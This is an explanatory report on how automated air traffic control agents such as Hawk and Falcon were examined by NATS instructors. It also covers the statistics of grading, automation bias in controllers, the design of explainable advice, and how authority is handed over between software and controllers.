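A certified assessor reads the reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, but the college expects trainees to get mostly full marks, and the assessor examines the reasons for every lower grade. A small, isolated error is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated one may. The assessor can therefore consider the circumstances of each error, but the result depends on one person's judgement.

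### Do instructors agree with one another?

Carvell and colleagues tested whether different instructors would give similar grades. They collected 19 runs of about 30 minutes, some by human trainees and some by agents, and replayed them in the twin. At least seven instructors graded each run independently, which took more than 66 hours of viewing in total.

One measure of agreement was Spearman's rho, which compares the order in which two instructors rank the same runs. If d is the difference between a run's two ranks and n is the number of runs, then without ties

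ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n · (n² − 1)]

A rho of 1 means two instructors ranked the runs in the same order, 0 means there is no relationship between their rankings, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. Suppose one instructor ranks five runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. They agree on three runs but swap first and third place, so rho is 0.6. Rho averaged 0.59 across pairs of Bluebird's instructors.

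Kendall's W measures agreement among the whole group. For each run, the researchers add up the ranks that all m instructors gave it. S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average:

W = 12 · S / [m² · (n³ − n)]

W is 1 if all the instructors rank the runs in the same order, which puts the totals as far apart as possible, and 0 if they disagree so much that all the totals are equal. For Bluebird's instructors, W was 0.64.

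The two results provide almost the same evidence, because average rho equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1) when everyone ranks the same runs. With seven instructors, a W of 0.64 corresponds to an average rho of 0.58. W also tends to be higher than rho in small groups. It is 0.8 in the example with two instructors. If seven instructors graded at random, W would average about 0.14.

Carvell and colleagues call the agreement "strong", but under common guidelines "moderate to substantial" would be a fair summary. On a scale for medical research, quoted in a forum discussion between Rick_SAS and Dennisky, correlations from 0.4 to 0.69 count as moderate. The documentation for *interpret_kendalls_w*, a function in a statistics package, describes a W between 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial.

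The researchers also shuffled the instructors' grades at random many times. The real agreement was well above that in any of the shuffled results, which rules out chance but does not show that the agreement was strong. Instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees, which is encouraging, but 19 runs are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Rank correlations also don't reflect how strict an instructor is. If one instructor grades every run a level lower than another, their rho is still 1, but their candidates could get different final results. To address this, Carvell and colleagues also used intraclass correlation, one version of which is lower when instructors differ in strictness, and found similar results. They did not test whether two assessors reading the same three reports would reach the same final judgement, which decides whether an agent passes.

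### The grades of January and August 2025

NATS examined two agents in January 2025: Hawk, which follows written rules, and Falcon, which optimises whole trajectories. Both failed. The developers revised Hawk, and it took the examination again in August. Carvell and colleagues report the assessor's final judgements.

| Agent and round | Competencies passed | Competencies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
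| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon passed coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Its individual grades for controlling were lower than Hawk's because it tends to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches.

In January, Hawk failed to get aircraft to their agreed exit levels on three occasions. One was so far from its level that it affected two other sectors above. The assessor also noted that Hawk had not tried an orbit, a full circle that gives an aircraft more time to lose height. The twin has no single clearance for an orbit, so Hawk would have had to build one from several turns.

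The reports also criticised Hawk's short-term planning. Its developers changed the rules so that it identified conflicts earlier, moved aircraft into position in advance and gave exit levels higher priority. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed exit level, and the assessor noted that Hawk prepared early for climbs and descents.

The choice of exercises may explain part of the improvement. Carvell and colleagues say their fidelity checks covered the three exercises used to assess the agents, which suggests that NATS used the same three in both rounds. By August, the developers had detailed reports on what Hawk had done wrong in January. Better planning should help in any traffic, but testing on new exercises would show how much of the improvement carries over to other traffic.

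### Safe distances without safe control

Both agents failed on safety, although neither lost separation. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation, and six in which Hawk had not. Hawk also gave one unsafe clearance, which it later corrected with headings. The report does not describe the clearance further, but Hawk may, for example, have cleared BAW123 to climb through AEU666's level and turned it away moments later. If another radio call had blocked the second instruction, BAW123 would have kept climbing towards AEU666.

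These faults are much more common than losses of separation, so even a short examination can find them. If Hawk's six failures to ensure separation came from one set of three runs, it averaged one every 15 minutes. Both agents would have scored perfectly on an automated count of losses over the same 90 minutes.

In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air navigation trade association CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon gave another explanation for part of the January result. To keep one agent running in real time, its developers had limited how far ahead it could plan, and it then sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon blamed a lack of processing power and considered the agent's basic method sound.

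He did not name the agent, but Falcon seems more likely because its optimisation takes more computing time. Developers could check his explanation by pausing the simulated traffic while the agent calculates. If its planning then became satisfactory, faster code might be enough. The agent would still need to pass at normal speed, because real aircraft keep moving while it calculates. Cannon said the agent would retake the course later in 2025, but the published August results cover only Hawk.

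### Has a learned agent taken the exam?

No results from a later round appear to be public, and neither Hawk nor Falcon uses reinforcement learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a reinforcement learning agent that has completed Machine Basic Training, but only in an imagined future trial. The only agents mentioned as having been assessed in the paper's discussion questions are rules-based and optimisation-based, and one of the questions is whether the examination would need changes for reinforcement learning.

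Mallard, the rules-based agent that tests its plans in simulation, has been run on only a few of the exercises. Kent and colleagues plan a full assessment and a comparison with human controllers on matched scenarios. The comparison would make the grades easier to interpret, because even qualified controllers might not get full marks from every instructor.

A reinforcement-learning agent would be harder than a trainee to improve between examinations. Retraining it to fix a safety fault could change any of its other decisions, so an earlier pass in coordination would be weak evidence of how well the new version coordinates. The new version would have to take the whole examination again.

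### What three half-hour runs can show

By the 3/n rule, 90 minutes without a loss of separation show only that the rate is below about two an hour, with 95% confidence. A rate of two an hour would mean 32 losses a day in a sector open for 16 hours. Carvell and colleagues reasonably present the examination as a more realistic measure of progress than most academic tests, but not as permission to control real aircraft.

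The examination gives a better, though still rough, estimate of the rate of more frequent errors. Six failures to ensure separation in 90 minutes are compatible with a true rate of about 1.5 to 9 an hour. If a revised agent made only three in its next 90 minutes, the drop could easily be luck, because an agent that still averaged six would make three or fewer about 15% of the time.

Another limitation is that the exercises are secret, so outside researchers cannot examine them or repeat the assessment. Carvell and colleagues reply that the exercises contain proprietary material and that trainees do not see theirs in advance either. They plan to release a set of open exercises, which will be good for comparing research agents but cannot serve as a hidden test, because developers will be able to practise on them. NATS could keep its own exercises secret and let the CAA or another outside examiner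 choose which ones to use.

The hardest problem is that the examination was designed for people. An instructor who sees a trainee separate two crossing jets can assume that the trainee would do the same if the callsigns changed or the map were turned by 90 degrees. An agent might not, for example if a programming error affects only headings near north. Instructors would not normally test for this, because no person would make that mistake.

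Some of the criteria also mean little for software. For example, "Maintains focus despite varying traffic levels" remained in scope, although a program does not get tired or bored as a trainee can. A program might instead run out of computing time as traffic grows, which has to be tested separately.

Carvell and colleagues argue that controlling is too complex to judge by numbers alone, so experts have to watch. This is a good reason to use instructors, who may well notice strange behaviour that no automated measure was designed to find, but only if the exercise happens to trigger it. Carvell and colleagues recognise part of this problem and list adapting human factors to machines as important future work.

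### What testers of automated cars do differently

Developers of automated cars often use scenario-based testing. They choose a situation, such as another car cutting in front, and vary details like the gap and the difference in speed. A program runs many versions and records collisions or other signs of danger. This can reveal that a car copes with a 30-metre gap in dry weather but fails with a 25-metre gap in rain.

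Carvell and colleagues distinguish their examination from this approach because good controlling is hard to express as numerical criteria. That is true of planning and controlling technique, but less so of ensured separation. After each clearance, a program can simulate the traffic with no further instructions, under different winds, climb rates and pilot delays, and check whether any aircraft come too close. Mallard already uses a similar check.

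If testers tried every combination of ten crossing angles, climb rates, pilot delays and wind settings in a conflict between BAW123 and AEU666, they would have 10,000 versions. Instructors would need 5,000 hours to watch them all at half an hour each, while one copy of the twin running 50 times faster than real time would need 100. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on a training simulator with automated pilots, similarly argues that human training lacks objective assessment that works at scale.

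Automated checks can still be wrong. To test the program, instructors could mark every failure to ensure separation in the 19 graded runs, and the developers could compare these with the program's results. Suppose the instructors mark 40 failures and the program finds 34 of them, along with ten others. The developers would need to investigate both the six it missed and the extra ten, because some of the ten may be real failures that the instructors overlooked. Once the program's results match the instructors' well enough, it can check thousands of runs and send the most doubtful ones to the instructors.

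### A stronger examination

A sound examination plan would combine both methods and set its standards before anyone sees the results.

| Addition | Reason |
|---|---|
| New exercises in every round, chosen by someone outside the development team | Improvement cannot come from knowing the exercises |
| Three instructors for each run | Their average grade is more reliable than one instructor's |
| Replays of trainees mixed with those of agents, without labels | Instructors apply the same standard to both |
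| Repeated runs of the same exercise | Aircraft performance varies, and so may the agent's choices |
| Thousands of automated variations | They cover combinations that a few exercises miss |
| Changes that should make no difference, such as new callsigns or a rotated map | They reveal mistakes that people would not make |
| A limit on radio use | The agent cannot rely on giving several clearances at once |

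If two instructors' scores have a correlation of 0.59, a standard formula gives the average of three instructors' scores a reliability of about 0.81. Three instructors would need 90 minutes between them for each half-hour exercise, much less than the time needed to watch thousands of variations.

NATS could base the required level of safety on its trainees' performance. The fidelity checks used 46 recorded trainee runs of the three assessment exercises, or about 23 hours of controlling. Instructors could count how often trainees who later passed the course failed to ensure separation in these runs, and require the agent to do at least as well. The standard for an agent may need to be stricter, since a trainee who passes continues to learn under supervision.

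If NATS decided that an agent must fail to ensure separation less than once in ten hours, the agent would have to complete about 30 hours without a failure. That is 60 half-hour exercises, or 90 hours of work in total, shared among three instructors. The examination would be substantial, but a provider that trains controllers has ample resources to run it. The twin's scenario generator could supply many of the exercises, but instructors would first need to check that each one contained a realistic problem.

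## Designing advice that controllers can judge

An agent that passed this examination would still make mistakes, and if it only recommends clearances, the controller has to catch them. Suppose the tool proposes turning AEU666 left by 15 degrees to keep it clear of BAW123. The controller can accept the turn, change it to 20 degrees, or reject it and find another solution. The controller may have only a few seconds to decide, while other pilots are calling on the radio.

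Controllers over-rely on the tool if they accept a bad turn that a quick check would have exposed, or miss a conflict because no warning appeared. Researchers call this automation bias. Controllers under-rely on the tool if they dismiss good advice, which then gives them more to read without helping them. In *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, Pham, Ali and colleagues argue for calibrated trust, which requires controllers to know what the tool does well and badly. If the tool is dependable for crossing aircraft in level flight but poor at predicting late descents, controllers should check its advice on descents more carefully.

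### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false warnings

Suppose a conflict detector flags 98% of real conflicts (its sensitivity) and 2% of the aircraft pairs that are not in conflict. Suppose also that 10 of every 1,000 pairs are in conflict.

| | Real conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9.8 | 19.8 | 29.6 |
| No warning | 0.2 | 970.2 | 970.4 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

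The detector classifies 98% of pairs correctly, yet two warnings in three are false, because there are so many more pairs without a conflict. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of pairs in conflict, then

share of warnings that are correct = s · p / [s · p + f · (1 − p)]

Detecting every conflict would raise the share of correct warnings only from 33% to 34%. For nine in ten warnings to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.11%. Developers could lower that rate by having the software warn only about pairs of aircraft that it predicts will pass very close, but it would then miss more real conflicts.

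The result also depends on the test traffic. If half of the 1,000 test pairs were in conflict, the same detector would give 490 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so 98% of its warnings would be correct. Controllers who trained on such exercises would greatly overestimate how often its warnings are correct in a real sector.

If each warning takes ten seconds to check, 30 warnings take five minutes, and the controller spends more than three of those minutes on false alarms. Controllers may start to dismiss warnings without looking properly. Only about one in 4,850 of the pairs without a warning is in conflict, so controllers may also see little reason to check those pairs and rely too much on the absence of a warning.

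### How often people follow wrong advice

Rejecting or changing a suggested clearance should take no more clicks than accepting it, because people are more likely to leave an error in place when correcting it takes effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI if correcting them meant extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

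Professionals doing their own work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and three other studies of this kind found much weaker evidence of it. This is a good reason to test a clearance tool with licensed controllers. They are not immune, though, and an experiment may miss bias that develops as they grow used to the tool over a year of daily use.

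Under-reliance on advice can be more common than over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. The experiment did not cover cases where people miss a problem because the software gives no alarm, which may be the greater danger for a controller.

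*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the effect of advice more directly by having pathology experts judge tissue samples first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, the experts moved to the other side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, or 38 in 560. This rate understates the risk from each piece of wrong advice because the advice was right in some of the 560 assessments. Time pressure made the errors from automation bias larger but not more frequent.

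Experiments on detecting aircraft conflicts suggest how automated advice affects people's decisions. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would lose separation, either alone or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. *Modelling Human Use of Automated Advice* reports that correct advice made people more accurate, while wrong advice made them less accurate or slower. The model that fitted these results assumes that people still judge for themselves, but that the advice holds back the answer that contradicts it. A controller who correctly rejects bad advice may therefore still lose time, so tests should measure speed as well as errors.

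### Advice in the controller's own style

Advice might be easier to judge if it resembled what the controller would have done anyway. Strategic conformance is the degree to which a tool's apparent way of solving problems matches its user's. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment on this with 16 controllers, three of them trainees, from the Shannon centre in Ireland.

In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts by changing aircraft headings and speeds. The researchers rotated each scenario and renamed its entry and exit points so that controllers would not notice they were solving the same conflict several times. In the fourth week, the same controllers received what looked like machine advice on these conflicts and had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half the proposals actually repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half came from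 a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but safely. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

They accepted 337 of the 512 proposals, or 65.8%.

| Proposals | Accepted | Average response time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 |
| In complex traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 |
| In simple traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 |

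Similarity made controllers more willing to accept advice, but it may not have helped them judge that advice. Every proposal was safe, so a controller who accepted them all without looking would have made no mistakes. In complex traffic, controllers had more to consider, yet they accepted more proposals, and Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully. The exercises left out wind and changes of level, and ran at four times real speed.

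The experiment also varied the tool's authority. In some runs a proposal lapsed after 15 seconds, and in others it took effect after that time unless the controller had rejected it. Changing this rule made no detectable difference, probably because controllers seldom let the time run out. A busy controller with a real radio might do so more often, and then the choice of rule would be important.

Controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions. Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated why in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a study of 14 Swedish controllers. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals in their own style (77.8%) and 12 of 18 in a colleague's (66.7%), a difference of only two proposals. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20, sometimes while disagreeing with the advice. Accepting everything was reasonable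 because the researchers had told them that every proposal would resolve the conflict, a guarantee that nobody can give in an operations room.

The most likely reason for the rejections is that controllers do not always solve the same conflict the same way. Westin found them fairly consistent about whether to turn one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but not about the direction or size of the turn. A tool that copied a controller's 35-degree right turn from last month could match the controller's strategy and still propose a turn the controller would not make today.

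### What MAHALO found

MAHALO, a later SESAR project, generated advice with machine learning and varied how much the display explained. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports on 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after two others were excluded because of faulty data. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received advice on two of those conflicts, nine times each, so that they saw every combination of three kinds of advice and three displays.

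Personal advice followed the controller's own earlier solutions, group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions, and optimised advice came from an algorithm that did not take controllers' habits into account. A single controller had too few solutions to train a reliable model, so the researchers based the personal advice on patterns they found in the records. The simplest display showed only the new heading. A fuller one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest also gave a written reason that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

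Controllers could accept the advice as given, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its level instead. Those in Sweden could also reject it outright. The project therefore has no single acceptance rate to compare with the 75% at Shannon.

In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal or group advice, but in one Swedish scenario they agreed with the optimised advice least. The optimised advice in Italy came early and aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for about 10.5. Controllers generally responded better to it when they normally left a distance close to the one it aimed for. A tool might therefore provide most of the benefit of personal advice by letting each controller set a preferred distance, above a safe minimum, and optimising the rest of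 the advice.

The fuller displays did not increase controllers' overall agreement with the advice. When controllers could see the planned distance, those who preferred a similar distance tended to respond as well as before or better, while the others usually responded worse. The researchers had expected more explanation to improve responses, but this result is arguably better, because an explanation should help controllers reject advice that doesn't suit the traffic. An explanation that raised acceptance of all advice would be dangerous. The evidence is modest because the researchers tested many measures in small groups, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

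*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sets out the project's thinking in a grid. Both "perfect AI" and "confusing AI" do the right thing, but the controller understands the reasons only with perfect AI. In the grid, advice counts as right when it matches the controller's own approach, but the advice and the approach can both be wrong. A tool that copies a controller's habit of relying on quick climbs will propose risky climbs that the same controller readily accepts.

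Westin and colleagues suggested that a tool should first give advice close to each controller's style, then gradually move towards better solutions as trust grows. In a thesis, Westin also warns of an ethical problem, that similarity can increase trust even if the tool performs no better. Personalised advice also makes it harder for a colleague who takes over the sector to understand what is going on. Advice based on techniques that all controllers learn in training, such as ensured separation, would avoid most of these problems.

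### Showing the safe options

A tool can also show which clearances are safe and let the controller choose. *Solution space path planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) reports that the Maastricht centre introduced such a display, LORD, in 2024. It marks the headings and speeds that would bring the selected aircraft into conflict. Controllers can solve the problem in their own way, so the tool does not need information about their style. However, they may not find an efficient solution.

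Zou and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that plans a whole path using the same picture of safe and unsafe areas. The algorithm took an average of 3.2 milliseconds per path in a Dutch sector, fast enough to show a new path as soon as the controller tries a different option. An engineer can trace each step of the search, but Zou and colleagues point out that this does not prove that controllers will understand the result. They have not yet tested whether controllers do.

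Such displays depend on accurate positions. In some studies, the positions that aircraft broadcast were wrong by as much as 7.5 nautical miles, and an error that large can make an unsafe gap between two aircraft look safe. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would notice such errors. Sixteen participants supervised automated advice, some of which was based on faulty positions. A display that clearly linked each unsafe area to the aircraft causing it helped them detect and diagnose the faults in complex traffic. But it also seemed to encourage them to take over from the automation whether or not anything was wrong, which a test that counted only detected faults would have missed.

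### What an explanation can show

Controllers watched the agents Hawk and Falcon on displays that put rings around the aircraft relevant to a decision and, for Falcon, added lines showing its plans. Procter and colleagues found that the rings helped controllers work out what an agent was reacting to, including when it was reacting to the wrong aircraft. Falcon's plans gave them more information, but one controller called the plans "a lot to interpret". Controllers did not always trust an agent they understood, and they became more negative each time it failed to plan early. The sessions were meant to improve the displays and did not measure how reliably controllers catch bad advice.

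Learned agents are harder to explain because there may be no written rule or plan to display. The Turing Institute's case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, examines what an assurance case for explaining such an agent should contain. The agent's pass in Machine Basic Training is imagined, as is the operational trial in which it recommends clearances and a controller decides. The case study therefore offers methods and questions but no evidence that controllers can supervise the agent.

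The case study separates explanations by audience. A developer may need to know which part of the reward influenced the agent's behaviour, and a regulator needs evidence linked to the standards for controllers. Controllers need a reason within seconds, in terms that fit the clearance they are about to issue. Four kinds of information could help.

| On the screen | Example | Likely cost in attention | How to check it |
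|---|---|---|---|
| Planned trajectory | AEU666's path for the next ten minutes | Low for one aircraft, high for a full sector | Compare it with the clearances the agent goes on to recommend |
| Aircraft that influenced the choice | A ring around BAW123 | A glance | Move BAW123 away in the twin and see whether the proposal changes |
| Counterfactual (what would have changed the choice) | "No turn if BAW123 were 5 miles further away" | Several seconds of reading | Move BAW123 by 5 miles and run the agent again |
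| Confidence value | "90%" | A glance, but easy to misread | Count how many proposals marked 90% ensured separation |

The Shannon controllers took about five seconds to respond to a proposal, so a sentence that takes four seconds to read would nearly double the time. A sensible display might show the trajectory and rings immediately, and the sentence only on request. Fuller explanations can wait until after the session. Pham and colleagues argue that when time is short, explanations mainly help people understand later situations. Mallard's designers have built a replay for this purpose, which links each conflict to the agent's chosen remedy and the resulting change of plan. Kent and colleagues consider this much detail an unnecessary burden during routine work.

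Confidence values need particular care. The case study proposes using the agent's value function, the second network that predicts future reward during training. A sudden fall in its prediction might warn the controller of trouble. But the predicted reward also falls when an aircraft has to fly far off its route, even if it is perfectly safe. Another candidate is policy entropy, which measures how evenly the agent's probabilities are spread over the possible actions:

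H = −Σ p · log₂(p)

If the agent gives a left turn and a right turn a probability of 50% each, H is 1, which suggests high uncertainty even though both turns may be safe. H falls to 0.08 if the agent gives one turn 99% and the other 1%, but the favoured turn may still be wrong because the agent has never encountered similar traffic. Neither number should appear on a controller's screen as a probability of safety unless developers have checked it against outcomes.

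### Checking that an explanation is true

Controllers can find an explanation convincing even if it has nothing to do with how the model produced its advice. If the display always put a ring around the nearest aircraft, controllers would often agree with it, because the nearest aircraft is often the important one. But the model's advice might depend on a different aircraft, and asking controllers whether the rings make sense would not reveal this.

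Developers can test the rings by changing the traffic and running the frozen agent again. For example, they could take 1,000 proposals, move the ringed aircraft well clear in each, and count how often the proposal changes, then repeat this with an aircraft that has no ring. If the proposal changes 900 times in the first test and 30 times in the second, the rings are informative. If it changes 400 and 350 times, controllers can learn little from the rings about the agent's choice.

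Two aircraft may each make the same turn necessary. If developers move only one, the turn is still needed, so they should also try moving both. The altered traffic must stay within the operational design domain, or the agent may react to the fact that the traffic is unusual. If the agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, developers need to compare the probabilities instead of single samples.

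The case study also lists methods for developers. Integrated gradients estimate how much each input, such as the distance to BAW123, contributed to a particular choice. Permutation importance measures how much worse the agent performs when one input is randomly shuffled. If shuffling the distances between aircraft hardly affected its performance, the developers would have good reason to worry that the agent had not learned to rely on them.

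Trajectories can also mislead when an agent chooses one clearance at a time. The agent has no stored plan, so any path on the screen is a forecast of what it will choose later. Hawk also has no plan beyond its next clearance, but controllers can look for signs of one in its past clearances and may then wait for a follow-up turn that Hawk never gives.

### Testing controllers with wrong advice

The assurance case for the example clearance tool includes the claim that controllers reject nearly all the bad proposals they see. The tool's developers can test this claim in a simulator by seeding errors, which means placing bad proposals among the correct ones.

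1. Recruit controllers who are qualified on the sector, and let them work with the tool until using it is routine.
2. Prepare equivalent exercises by rotating the traffic and renaming the entry and exit points, as the Shannon researchers did with their scenarios. Each controller works some with the tool and some without it, and half of them start without it.
3. Have instructors seed different kinds of error: a turn towards a third aircraft, a climb that is safe only at a typical rate, a proposal based on a clearance that nobody entered, and a real conflict for which the tool shows nothing.
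4. Record whether the controller catches each error, how long it takes, and what clearance the controller gives instead. Count rejected good proposals as well, because someone who rejects everything catches every error.
5. Reveal the seeded errors only after the last exercise, so that controllers do not start looking for them.

For conflicts that the tool misses, the developers should compare controllers using the tool with the same controllers working alone. If they notice a conflict six minutes ahead without the tool and three minutes ahead with it, they still prevent a loss of separation but have fewer ways to do so. In some exercises, the developers could also pause the simulator before a proposal appears and ask for the controller's own solution, as in the pathology study. This shows which decisions the advice changed. It should not be the only method, because controllers may check advice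 more critically when they have just committed to an answer.

The rate of seeded errors is a compromise. If one proposal in five is wrong, controllers will soon check everything, but at the one in 10,000 that the assurance case permits, the test would take years. Suppose 24 controllers work for ten hours each, the tool gives 20 proposals an hour, and one in 50 is wrong. They will see 96 wrong proposals among 4,800. If they catch 90, the catch rate is 94%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 87% to 97%. The true range is somewhat wider, because each controller judges several of the errors.

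The developers still need to know whether the tool makes control safer overall. Let e be the share of conflicts for which the tool's advice is wrong, m the share of wrong proposals that controllers follow, and r the share of conflicts in which they fail to ensure separation although the advice is right. If controllers resolve every wrong proposal they catch safely, then

failure rate with the tool = e · m + (1 − e) · r

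Suppose controllers working alone fail to ensure separation in 20 conflicts out of 1,000. With the tool, r is 0.5% and controllers follow 40% of wrong proposals, which is high automation bias. If 1% of the advice is wrong, they fail in about 9 conflicts out of 1,000, less than half as many as without the tool. If 5% is wrong, they fail in about 25, which is more than without the tool. The failure rates with and without the tool are equal when about 3.8% of the advice is wrong.

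The value of e has to come from tests of the tool, because the instructors chose the error rate in the exercises. The value of m may be higher in service than in the test, since controllers who rarely see wrong advice are likely to check less. Developers can allow for this by assuming that controllers follow every wrong proposal. With 1% wrong advice, controllers would then fail in about 15 conflicts out of 1,000, which is still fewer than 20.

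These totals treat all failures as equally serious. A controller working alone may fail to ensure separation by relying on a normal rate of climb, which usually works, whereas a faulty tool's advice may turn two aircraft towards each other. Instructors should therefore grade the severity of each failure, and the developers should compare the serious failures separately.

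## Planning the handover between machine and controller

When a tool only recommends clearances, the controller directs every aircraft and already knows the traffic if a recommendation is wrong. If software issues clearances itself, a controller may have to take over aircraft that no person has been directing. The provider has to plan this handover in advance because the aircraft keep moving while the controller works out what is happening.

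*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" conveys little about who controls or oversees what. The paper distinguishes an information loop, which keeps a person aware of the situation, from a control loop, in which the person's actions change the situation. A controller who can read every clearance on a list but can't stop one before the pilot acts on it is only in the information loop.

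### Four ways to share authority

| Arrangement | Who watches whom | What happens when the machine stops |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | The controller directs all aircraft and checks each proposal | Proposals disappear, but the controller still knows the traffic |
| The machine acts on consent | The controller approves each clearance before the software sends it | No new clearances go out, and the controller has to find solutions alone |
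| The machine acts unless stopped | The controller looks for clearances to cancel | The controller has to find out which clearances pilots have already received |
| The machine handles some aircraft | The controller directs the rest and supervises the machine's | The controller suddenly has more aircraft, some of them barely familiar |

Requiring the controller's consent before the machine acts can make the controller do the work twice. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) argues that checking a computer's solution may take a controller longer than finding one. Letting the machine act unless the controller stops it saves that time, but the controller's silence then counts as approval, even if the controller was busy on the telephone.

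Maastricht's ARGOS project plans to have software handle routine flights and controllers handle complex ones. Controllers would stay in practice because they would still do the whole job for some of the traffic. The difficulty comes when a flight handled by the software conflicts with one handled by the controller. Suppose the software is directing AEU666 in level cruise and the controller is directing BAW123, which has to climb through AEU666's level. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza et al., 2022) sets out the options. The controller can resolve the conflict or give BAW123 to the software as well. The software can propose a solution or steer AEU666 around BAW123 by itself. If the software steers AEU666 while the controller is also turning BAW123, each may keep reacting to the other's move, so the provider has to decide beforehand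 who acts.

### Why a monitor loses the traffic picture

Controllers build their picture of the traffic largely by making decisions. A controller who clears BAW123 to level 290 has compared it with AEU666 and chosen the level, and so expects the climb to stop there. If software gives the clearance, the controller sees the same symbols on the screen but hasn't compared the aircraft or chosen the level.

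Experiments support this explanation. The research review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes a study by Endsley and Rodgers in which controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. Willems and Truitt found that passive controllers answered questions about the traffic more slowly, and remembered less of it as the load increased.

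Design can reduce the monitoring problem. Neogi and colleagues point out that the report usually cited on this subject called people poor passive monitors, not poor monitors in general. One experimental remedy is to give controllers more to do when their attention drops. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a system that estimates vigilance from brain signals and eye movements and adjusts the level of automation. Its developers tried it on 14 professionals.

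Dividing the aircraft between software and controller doesn't remove the problem either. In an experiment by de Rooij and colleagues, six Maastricht controllers worked 90 minutes of simulated traffic, with 15 to 30 aircraft at a time, and could give any flight to the software or take it back. The software had control for 77% of the total flight time. All six controllers paid less attention to its flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. A conflict alert surprised one controller, who had missed an aircraft emerging from "a sea of blue aircraft", blue being the colour that marked the software's flights on the screen. The simulation had no wind, pilot delays or spoken radio, so controllers in a real sector would have had less attention to spare.

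*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft, reports a later experiment in which fourteen controllers tried two fixed ways of dividing flights between themselves and the software. When the division followed traffic flows, the conflict alert went off for eight of them, mainly because the software started descents towards Amsterdam later than a controller would have. It never went off when flights likely to affect each other were assigned to the same side. The experiment used a single traffic sample, but it suggests that how a provider divides the traffic matters more than how much of it the machine handles.

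### Experiments on taking over

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid for detecting conflicts. The simulation represented Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share responsibility for separation. In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better with less mental effort. In the second it was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without the aid. The second result comes from that one conflict, and Free Flight gives controllers less to do than an ordinary sector does. The study still shows that an aid can help on average but make controllers worse at detecting a conflict when it fails.

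*Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation from May 2015 that measured how quickly controllers act on a conflict that software has found. Eight retired American controllers each ran a busy high-altitude sector. In some runs their screens hid all the traffic until the software detected a conflict, then showed everything with the two aircraft highlighted. In others they watched the traffic as usual and pressed a key when they found a conflict themselves.

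| Share of conflicts with a clearance within 30 seconds | Software detected the conflict | Controller detected it |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicts | 49% | 59% |
| Traffic 20% above normal | 51% | 64% |
| At least one aircraft climbing or descending | 36% | 43% |

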